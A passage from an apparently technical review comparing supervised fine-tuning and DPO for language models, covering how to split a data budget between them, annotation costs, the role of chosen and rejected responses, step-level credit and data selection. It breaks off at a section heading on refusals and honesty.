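In the dialogue experiment, which used a dataset of 170,000 conversations, DPO produced responses that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the test set. It did about as well as generating 128 responses to every prompt and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest, which takes far more computation. But this DPO model was first trained with SFT on the same chosen responses, so the result shows what DPO can add to SFT and doesn't test DPO as a replacement for it.

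### Dividing one budget five ways

Neither of those experiments varied the amount of data. Raghavendra and colleagues did so in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget for SFT and the rest for preference pairs. For instance, with a budget of 10,000 and a 25% SFT share, they ran SFT on 2,500 demonstrations and then DPO on 7,500 pairs. They used different prompts in the two stages because early trials had shown that reusing prompts reduced the benefit.

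They studied four tasks separately, each with its own training data and test:

| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Human-written summaries of Reddit posts | Human comparisons of summaries | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated response to each prompt | The highest- and lowest-rated responses | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o |
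| Instruction following | Machine-written responses from Tulu 3 | Machine-made pairs from Tulu 3 | Share of instructions followed, checked by a program |
| School mathematics | Correct solutions by GPT-4o | Solutions by a fine-tuned Llama model, scored by GPT-4o | Share of correct answers |

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, the best mixtures had a larger share of preference pairs, often three for every demonstration. The pattern was similar when KTO replaced DPO. In mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

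At larger budgets, the split between SFT and DPO data could matter more than the total. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs) did as well as 20,000 with a 75% share (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). Nearly all of the additional examples in the larger dataset were demonstrations, so on these tasks more than 13,000 extra demonstrations added almost nothing when DPO followed SFT.

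The threshold of 1,000 examples is less certain. Every run made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so a set of 100 pairs gave DPO only about 12 updates. DPO's learning rate was also a tenth of SFT's, and $\beta$ stayed at 0.1 throughout the main runs. DPO may have done badly on small datasets partly because it had barely begun to train. More passes or a higher learning rate might have moved the threshold, though they might also have caused overfitting.

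The mathematics data favoured SFT in another way. GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, while a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions in the preference pairs and GPT-4o only scored them. A developer who can get demonstrations from a strong model faces the same choice, but the experiment varies the source of the text as well as the training method.

All the pairs were also offline data, so the experiments don't show how SFT would compare with online DPO.

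### The cold start problem

DPO applied directly to a base model did much worse than SFT. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all with DPO on any of the four tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics. SFT improved steadily with more data at every model size.

A small amount of SFT recovered most of the lost performance. Raghavendra and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 examples and compared SFT shares of 10%, 1% and zero. The benefit grew gradually with the SFT share in instruction following, but a small share made a large difference in mathematics. They report that using less than 10% of the data budget for SFT improved results on mathematical benchmarks by 15% to 20%.

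In one test problem, a shopper can buy a pair of boots or two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model simply answered $200. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, the model set out numbered steps and correctly added the heels to $99, but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After DPO on 10,000 pairs without SFT, the model numbered its lines, made up a cost of $38 for the boots, and then repeated the same meaningless sum line after line. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations followed by DPO on 9,000 pairs, the model solved the problem.

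Response lengths are consistent with this. Over 50 test problems, responses averaged 289 characters for the base model, 568 after DPO alone and 446 after SFT followed by DPO, compared with 457 in the training data. DPO alone had taught the model to produce text that resembled worked solutions, but not to reason or to end its responses.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to DPO's penalty for departing from the base model's style of answer, and they tested this by lowering $\beta$. Accuracy in mathematics rose only slightly, so the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

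Another possible cause is the way they made the pairs. The model that wrote the solutions had already been trained with SFT on 1,000 demonstrations in the numbered format, so in many pairs both solutions probably used it. If a response's log-probability is the sum of one part for its format and another for its mathematical content, the format parts largely cancel in the margin when both responses share a format, and DPO does little to make that format more likely. SFT raises both parts for every demonstration. If this explanation is right, pairs that contrast a worked solution with a bare answer should reduce the cold start problem, but the experiments did not test such pairs separately.

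### Larger models and a wide range of good splits

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) extended this design to Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They used the same four kinds of task and five splits, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples in most experiments. They measured how many splits came close to the best, rather than looking for a single best split.

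If a developer accepts a score within 10% of the best, the acceptable splits of the data budget span 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. A span of 75% could cover every SFT share from a quarter of the budget to all of it. However, a 10% tolerance is generous. When the best accuracy is 80%, a model that scores 72% is still acceptable, and many comparisons between training methods are decided by smaller differences than that.

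This finding is compatible with the fourfold saving in the earlier experiments. Each extra example adds less accuracy as the dataset grows, so a small loss of accuracy can be equivalent to losing much of the data. Suppose that each doubling of the dataset adds two points of accuracy. A poor split that lowers accuracy by four points is then equivalent to discarding three quarters of the data. But if the best score is 80%, the poor split still scores 76%, which is within 5% of the best.

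The range of acceptable splits generally widened as models grew. This is partly because 10% of a higher score allows a larger absolute loss, and Wang and colleagues caution that larger models may not be intrinsically less sensitive to the split. They also found that developers can choose a split using a small model. They tried all five splits on the smallest model in a family, took the middle of the range that came within 5% of the best, and used that split for the larger models. For models between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the chosen split stayed within 5% of the best in 94.3% of cases.

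Results below 5,000 examples were so noisy that more data sometimes made a model worse, and Wang and colleagues left those budgets out of their analysis of model size. The earlier finding that SFT alone performs best below 1,000 examples comes from this noisy range, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that mixtures perform best at 10,000.

They also replaced DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that generates several new responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. A wide range of splits again worked well, and this range again carried over from small models to larger ones, so the broad pattern is not specific to offline pairs. All the scoring was automatic, with no human judges. A program checked the mathematics and the instruction following, a reward model scored helpfulness, and summaries were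 scored by their word overlap with a reference.

### A near tie on a very small model

At the other end of the scale, Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They had 283,011 labelled examples, and ran each training method once:

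| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 89.87% |
| DPO alone | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each figure is a method's best score on 40,430 development examples, which Feng and Yang also used to choose the best point in training. The figures span 0.6 points, and each has a sampling error of about ±0.3 points. There was no cold start problem, which at first seems to contradict the results in mathematics.

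The reason is that the two methods were doing almost the same thing. Each preference pair consisted of the right label and the wrong one. With only two possible labels, the wrong one adds no information. The losses are nearly identical too. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The two probabilities must sum to 1, so the right label has probability $\sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without a reference model, which gives

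$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

With $\beta = 1$ the two methods would be the same. The experiment used 0.2, which changes how strongly each example counts but not which answer it favours. The experiment is a useful check on the mathematics, but it provides almost no evidence about open-ended responses, where ruling out one bad answer leaves many other possible answers.

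Their second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, was open-ended but had very little data. DPO raised the score for overlap with the original text by 0.19 points out of 100 with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65 pairs, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. They then added more rejected continuations to make 325 pairs from 65 prompts, but DPO brought no gain. As with the rankings in InstructGPT, extra pairs from the same prompts helped much less than their number would suggest.

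The paraphrase experiment is more informative about the effect of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Raghavendra and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used LoRA without comparing it with training all the weights. On GPT-2, LoRA lowered accuracy by more than a point compared with full training. DPO added 0.78 points to SFT with LoRA but only 0.18 with full training. If the same holds for larger models, experiments with LoRA overestimate what DPO adds. Single runs on one small model cannot establish that, and nobody has repeated the large-budget experiments with full training to check.

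### Comparing by cost

A developer pays for annotations, not for examples. The table takes the two datasets that performed equally well and applies the annotation prices that Raghavendra and colleagues report, including $0.67 for a human comparison:

| Unit | 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs | 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4.0 |
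| Machine annotation | $7 | $40 | 5.7 |
| Human annotation, $0.50 per demonstration | $3,140 | $10,850 | 3.5 |
| Human annotation, $1.00 per demonstration | $3,760 | $18,350 | 4.9 |

The dataset with more pairs is better value at all these prices. Its advantage is greatest with machine annotation, where a demonstration costs about twice as much as a label.

Raghavendra and colleagues also recalculated their results for mathematics and instruction following, with the price of a demonstration ranging from a fifth of the price of a preference pair to ten times that price. SFT alone was the best choice only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preference pairs. Wang and colleagues tried price ratios from 1 to 10 in mathematics and found that the range of good splits between SFT and DPO grew as demonstrations became more expensive. They excluded DPO without SFT from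 this analysis because it had consistently done worse than the other splits.

Both groups ignore the cost of training, which is reasonable for human data but less so for cheap machine annotation. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate this cost at about $0.00001 per example, but their figures of one hour at $1.75 for 10,000 examples give $0.000175. Wang and colleagues estimate up to $0.0003 per example for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, more than a quarter of the $0.0011 price of a machine-made label. Including these costs would slightly reduce the price advantage of pairs but not reverse it. Tuning could matter more, since each extra setting of $\beta$ or the learning rate repeats the training cost.

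### How results grow with the amount and source of data

More preference data generally makes DPO models better and their results steadier, but how quickly this happens depends heavily on who or what produced the pairs. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine-made pairs at equal cost. They used each set first for SFT on the chosen responses and then for DPO, so their results don't show how much each method contributed.

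They price a human pair at $1.30, about twice the earlier estimate, and a machine-made pair at about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or roughly 98,000 machine-made pairs for helpfulness. Models trained on machine-made pairs made most of their gains in the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off or declined. Human pairs had little effect on helpfulness until the budget reached $13,000, when they overtook the best machine-made result on two of the three models. On summarisation, human pairs never caught up. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 72% with machine-made pairs and 59% with human ones.

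Even the machine-made pairs were more expensive than they had to be. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged every pair 32 times, which accounted for nearly all of the cost. Judging each pair once would have cut the price for helpfulness about twentyfold, to about $0.0005 per pair. It would also have reversed roughly 8% of the labels, because on average 92% of the individual judgements agreed with the majority.

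A small human dataset could also do harm. Qwen2.5 7B could already summarise fairly well before any fine-tuning, and its win rate halved before it recovered:

| Human pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a few examples disrupts a skill the model already has, and that it takes more examples to improve the skill. The other two models could hardly summarise at the start and showed no such dip. Results from a base model that lacks a skill may therefore be a poor guide to results from one that has it.

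The comparison probably makes machine-made data look somewhat better than it is. One language model labelled the pairs and another judged the results, so any preferences they share would raise the scores. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. But each figure comes from only 50 comparisons, and both annotators were members of the research team.

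The human datasets also differed widely. Training on more pairs from HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistant responses under written guidelines, steadily improved helpfulness. SHP infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and models trained on it fell below their starting points in all three families. Removing duplicates and restricting the data to relevant topics did not close the gap.

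## Experiments on which part of a pair the model learns from

Experiments with a fixed budget can show how many preference pairs to collect, but not what the rejected responses contribute. If a model learns mainly from the chosen responses, a developer could discard the rejected ones and use SFT. If it learns mainly from the difference between the two, the chosen responses don't need to be very good. Researchers have found evidence for both possibilities, in some cases with the same starting model.

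### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses independently. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tulu 3 and took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with five responses that they ranked with a large reward model. When the worst response was always the rejected one, using the best instead of the second-worst as the chosen response raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 25.8% to 36.5%. The choice of rejected response made a difference of only 2.9 points when the best response was always the chosen one.

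A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so either the better response or the wider gap could have caused the rise of 10.7 points. Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate these causes. To raise the quality of the chosen responses without changing the gap, they improved the rejected responses by about the same amount.

| What they changed | Change in reward score | Change in win rate |
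|---|---|---|
| Quality of both responses, with a gap of about 3.5 | +2.2 | +8.7 points |
| Quality of both responses, with a gap of about 1.4 | +3.0 | +7.1 points |
| Gap only, from 1.9 to 3.5 | +1.6 | +1.4 points |
| Gap only, from 1.3 to 4.5 | +3.2 | +0.8 points |

One extra point of quality added between two and four points to the win rate, while one extra point of gap added less than one. Developers often sample several responses to a prompt and pair the best with the worst. Pan and colleagues argue that this works mainly because the best response in a larger sample is better.

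The effect of quality was smaller on tests with checkable answers. The same improvements in quality added 1.9 to 3.1 points on an instruction-following test and 0.7 to 2.8 points on school mathematics.

### When DPO nearly becomes SFT

Pan and colleagues also prove that in one setting the rejected responses hardly matter. A person or a stronger model writes the chosen responses in advance, and the policy writes new rejected responses as training proceeds. When $\beta$ is small, the DPO gradient is then approximately

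$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\right)$$

This is the gradient of SFT on the chosen responses, with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The result follows because a policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over responses the policy generates, is exactly zero. While the margins are small, every pair has a weight close to one half, so the terms that push down the rejected responses cancel over many samples. The small differences in weight produce the KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues obtained a similar result with a linear loss, which gives every pair the same weight.

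The terms cancel only if the rejected responses come from the current policy and nobody has selected them for being bad. In an ordinary preference dataset, other models wrote many of the rejected responses and a judge ranked them lower, so the terms don't cancel.

Pan and colleagues tested the theorem by training on the best UltraFeedback responses, once with SFT and once with DPO that used the model's own responses as the rejected ones. SFT reached a 35.8% win rate on AlpacaEval and DPO reached 37.6%. With Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%. The table compares the UltraFeedback results with those for ordinary DPO. Its last column averages the scores for general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and school mathematics.

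| Training | AlpacaEval | Average of the other four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None after the original SFT | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 68.1 |
| DPO, best over self-generated | 37.6 | 68.6 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| DPO, second-worst over worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

SFT on the best responses improved AlpacaEval scores nearly as much as DPO did. On the other four tests, SFT gained 3.1 points, half the 6.2 points that DPO gained using the best and worst responses. The rejected responses therefore added something that SFT missed, but a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would not have noticed.

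The rejected response can matter even if its exact quality does not. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm in the loss amplifies the rejected response's effect. If a response has a probability of 1%, adding half a percentage point raises its log-probability by 0.41, while removing half a point lowers it by 0.69. Lowering the probability of a rejected response therefore changes the margin more than raising that of an equally likely chosen response by the same amount.

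### Learning from responses worse than the model's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the opposite case, in which the chosen responses are poor. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They trained two Llama models on the rest and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
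|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT made the models worse, as one would expect from imitating weaker models. DPO used the same chosen responses and made both models slightly better. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points with DPO and lost 7.8 with SFT. Geng and colleagues propose that a difference in quality between the two responses, or delta, can be enough to improve a model even when neither response is as good as what it already writes.

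They tested this idea on a feature that is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response before training:

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

After DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, although it had never seen a training response with more than three. Two control runs, one with equal numbers of headings in each pair and one with the preference reversed, show that the difference in headings caused this, not DPO training in general. The experiment also shows a danger of training on such pairs, which favoured more headings but did not indicate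 where to stop.

To test general ability, Geng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B's own answers as the chosen responses and those of the 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the model could already write. DPO still raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but they are in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

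The largest experiment started from the same Tulu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. In the original Tulu 3 recipe, large models write responses to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores them, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen2.5 1.5B every rejected one, with no judge to score them. The SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. DPO raised this to 63.4 with the Qwen pairs and 63.0 with the original ones. A similar comparison on OLMo 2 7B also gave nearly equal scores, 55.0 and 54.8.

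Labelling the pairs by model size worked surprisingly well. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

However, Qwen2.5 3B was not really weaker than the model it helped to train. Its average was 57.5, and it scored 63.1% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, against the SFT model's 31.2%, so part of the improvement may come from learning from a model that was better at mathematics. The pairs from Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.5B are a stricter test on most skills. In school mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% and the SFT model 76.0%, yet DPO on these pairs raised the SFT model's score to 79.8%.

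Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same pattern in Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason at length. They first used DPO on pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. This improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics about as much as DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse. When stronger models wrote the chosen solutions, scores in science and programming improved further, but those in mathematics hardly did.

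A difference in model size doesn't always help. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on pairs from 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models, both trained to search for information, lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. Among pairs with exactly one correct response, labels based on model size were right for 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs in search tasks but only about 66% in reasoning tasks.

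### How two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Here a model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it classifies each input by which side of the plane perpendicular to that direction the input is on. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees, 70% to 54 degrees and 60% to 72 degrees.

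Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns to prefer the labels of a 70% teacher to those of a 60% teacher. On average, each training step moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. If both directions have length 1, the better teacher's has a component of 0.59 along the true direction (the cosine of 54 degrees) and the worse teacher's has a component of 0.31. The difference is 0.28, which is positive even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

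The difference also contains the teachers' errors. In a space of many dimensions, these are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors, so they do little harm at first. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student. But the errors accumulate, and training has to stop before they outweigh the benefit.

The proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the errors of the student and both teachers are all at right angles, the student in this example can reach at most about 80.2%. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the subtraction and the limit rises to about 87%. Pairing two sizes of the same model family, as Geng and colleagues did, may therefore help, because related models may share many of their mistakes. Their experiments do not isolate that effect.

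### Whether both results can be right

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can go beyond its chosen responses. Another of Pan and colleagues' theorems helps to reconcile the two claims. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt. If the two responses in each pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

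$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This holds even when the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the best DPO policy only reproduces the chosen responses. The idea that the chosen responses limit DPO comes from this case. But $\beta$ is usually around 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power.

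Suppose a model checks its work in 40% of its answers and is trained on pairs from weaker models, which checked their work in 20% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model's rate towards 20%. By the formula, DPO would raise it to 60% with $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. Training normally stops long before the rate gets that high, but the direction is the same as in the experiment with headings. Pan and colleagues' own formula therefore predicts that DPO can learn from weak pairs.

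They also state that DPO cannot change the probability of a good response that is missing from the dataset. This could be true only if training could adjust each response's probability separately. A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so it can generalise from two or three headings to 81.

Geng and colleagues found that the absolute quality of the chosen responses still matters, up to a point. They built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models and took the best result for each model that generated chosen responses. DPO improved the SFT model less when the generator was much weaker. Once the generator was about as good as the model being trained, stronger generators brought little further gain. The quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered too, but only up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. SFT helped only when the generator was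 stronger than the model being trained, and its results kept improving as the generator got stronger.

Pan and colleagues found no such plateau, probably because they relied mainly on AlpacaEval. Models trained on Geng and colleagues' three weak datasets scored from 15.8 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval, but their averages over all 11 benchmarks ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4. The choice of benchmark can also change which method looks better. Geng and colleagues found that DPO with chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on responses from a 72-billion-parameter one. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the best responses easily beat DPO on the two worst when tested on AlpacaEval, but the two methods were level on the other four tests.

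A developer who has much better responses than the model can write should therefore get a large improvement from SFT alone, and rejected responses can add to it. Without such responses, SFT helps little, and pairs with a clear difference in quality become more valuable. But two very good responses can make a poor pair. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, DPO made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that training in these cases lowered the probability of responses that were better than the model's own.

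### Which steps deserve the credit

DPO applies one label to a whole response. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, but the loss pushes down the probability of all ten. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured how much this matters. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, trained 7-billion-parameter models on them with SFT, and then tried to get more out of the same problems:

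| Further training | Result compared with SFT |
|---|---|
| DPO on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions | No improvement |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | Like twice as many problems |
| DPO on step-level pairs | Like eight times as many problems |

The step-level pairs came from eight wrong solutions per problem, sampled from the SFT model. After each step of a wrong solution, the model finished the problem several times to estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer. The solution was cut off at the first step where this chance was lowest, and the shortened version became the rejected response. The rejected response therefore ended at the decisive mistake, and DPO did not penalise the steps after it.

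Setlur and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the two responses in a pair share all their steps up to some point and differ only in the next one. The log-probabilities of the shared steps cancel, so the margin depends only on the step that differs. They prove that, with the right choice of pairs, DPO is then equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by how much it changes the chance of success.

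The eightfold gain is smaller when measured in errors. With SFT, the error rate fell in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on school mathematics and $D^{-0.05}$ on competition problems, where $D$ is the number of training problems. At those rates, eight times as many problems cut errors by 27% and 10% respectively. The method also uses more computation to make up for having fewer problems. If a solution has ten steps and each step needs five continuations, eight wrong solutions per problem require 400 continuations. This is worthwhile when new problems are scarce, but less so when a stronger model can easily write more.

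Final answers may be a poor guide to which solution in a pair is more useful. Lee and colleagues had one model write all the solutions and trained Nemotron-8B on pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. Its average mathematics score rose from 71.1% to 73.0% when correct solutions were chosen over incorrect ones, and to at least 71.9% with every other combination, including incorrect solutions chosen over correct ones. They conclude that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the answer. But reversed labels also helped, so some of the gain may come from DPO training on this kind of text, whatever the labels.

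Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, applied DPO to only 40% of the tokens in each pair, keeping those on which a reference model fits the label better than the policy does. When the reference model was the same size as the policy, a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on ArenaHard was 17.9%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary DPO. That difference could easily be chance on 500 prompts. With a 33-billion-parameter reference model, the win rate was 26.9%, but another method that used the same large model reached 24.7% without selecting tokens. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the stronger reference model.

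### Who wrote the responses

The usefulness of a rejected response also depends on whether the model might have written it. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on chosen responses, using artificial tasks where the reward depended only on response length. DPO did much better than SFT when the shortest response was best, but the two performed equally well when the best length was the dataset average, about 200 tokens.

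Suppose the shorter response in each pair is preferred, and response lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens. The chosen responses would then average 100 tokens. A model that imitated them perfectly would also average 100, while DPO could keep shortening its responses towards zero. SFT is enough when the model already tends to write the best kind of response, but not when that kind is rare. DPO also outperformed SFT on real preference data, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, though a reward model judged both comparisons.

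Tajwar and colleagues then varied how often they sampled new responses from the policy. Frequent sampling helped when good responses were rare at the start and made little difference when they were already common. On tasks that rewarded short answers, DPO with fresh responses did better than ordinary DPO or reinforcement learning. Sampling therefore seems to help by finding responses that the dataset lacks, while the rejected response in each new pair seems to help training move away quickly from worse responses.

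A small share of on-policy data can be enough to improve results. Pan and colleagues mixed rejected responses from the model itself into their UltraFeedback pairs. With the best responses as the chosen ones, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. The on-policy responses also lowered truthfulness by about two points in this dataset. When the chosen responses were the second-worst, a 10% share added only about two points to the win rate, so on-policy rejected responses did not make up for poor chosen ones.

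For SFT, a model's own correct solutions can be more useful than those of a stronger model. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, training on one self-generated solution per problem beat training on one GPT-4 or Gemini solution by more than a percentage point. The base model already gave solutions from its own model family a higher probability, so it may have had less need to memorise unfamiliar wording. But Setlur and colleagues checked only the final answers, and some solutions with correct answers included irrelevant or mistaken steps. Adding more of these solutions for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and in school mathematics it made the model worse.

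*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the kind of response a model benefits from changes during alignment, so a fixed share of on-policy data is unlikely to suit the whole of training.

### Training on a small share of the pairs

If a model learns much more from some pairs than from others, a developer might get the same result from a fraction of the dataset. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margin. They calculated the margins with a different model that had already had preference training, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

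| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The selected pairs matched or beat the full dataset. But a random tenth of the data came within 1.3 points of the full dataset every time, and beat it on Skywork. Most of the saving therefore comes from redundancy in the datasets, and careful selection adds about one point. A difference of that size in one dataset could be chance, although it appeared in all four.

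Qi and colleagues justify choosing pairs with the smallest margins on the grounds that these pairs get more weight in the DPO gradient. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) likewise argues that pairs with a large difference in quality stop being informative once the model separates them easily. This applies only after the model has learned the difference, since every pair starts with a weight of one half. Choosing the smallest margins also brings in pairs with a negative margin, some of which will be mislabelled.

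Lee and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the largest differences in quality. A language model rated the reasoning in each solution, and the most useful rating was for how well each step followed from the one before. Training on 5,000 of the 16,500 pairs gave accuracy on hard mathematics within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%. They mainly compared this result with the full set, not with a random 5,000 pairs, so redundancy may explain much of it too.

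The two approaches measure different gaps, so they conflict less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues measured how much better one text is than the other, while Qi and colleagues measured how clearly a trained model already separates them. A pair with an obvious difference in quality that the model has not yet learned would be valuable by both measures. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) scored many responses to each prompt, picked seven that ranged from the lowest score to the highest, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair. Pan and colleagues cite it as evidence that moderate gaps work best.

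These methods choose among pairs that already have labels, so they save training time but don't reduce labelling costs. The time saved is also less than the 10% figure suggests. Qi and colleagues' method needs four forward passes for every pair in the full dataset, which takes about half as much computation as one pass of DPO training on that dataset with models of the same size. Training on the selected tenth brings the total to about 60% of a full DPO pass, though the computation per model is lower if the developer reuses the selection for several models. To save on labels, developers would have to choose the pairs before anyone labels them, as Han and colleagues propose.

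## Experiments on refusals, honesty and character

Most of the experiments so far measured general quality, such as win rates in chat or accuracy in mathematics. Developers also use SFT and DPO to teach particular behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting ignorance, but few studies give both methods the same data for one behaviour. In the closest comparison, four of five models resisted a user's mistaken opinion better after SFT than after DPO, while three of the five blocked slightly more harmful requests after DPO. The experiments on factual accuracy and toxicity lack a matched SFT control. One study of personality trained models with both methods on the same dialogues, but it relied on questionnaires, which only weakly predict how a model behaves.

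### Why the answer may depend on the behaviour

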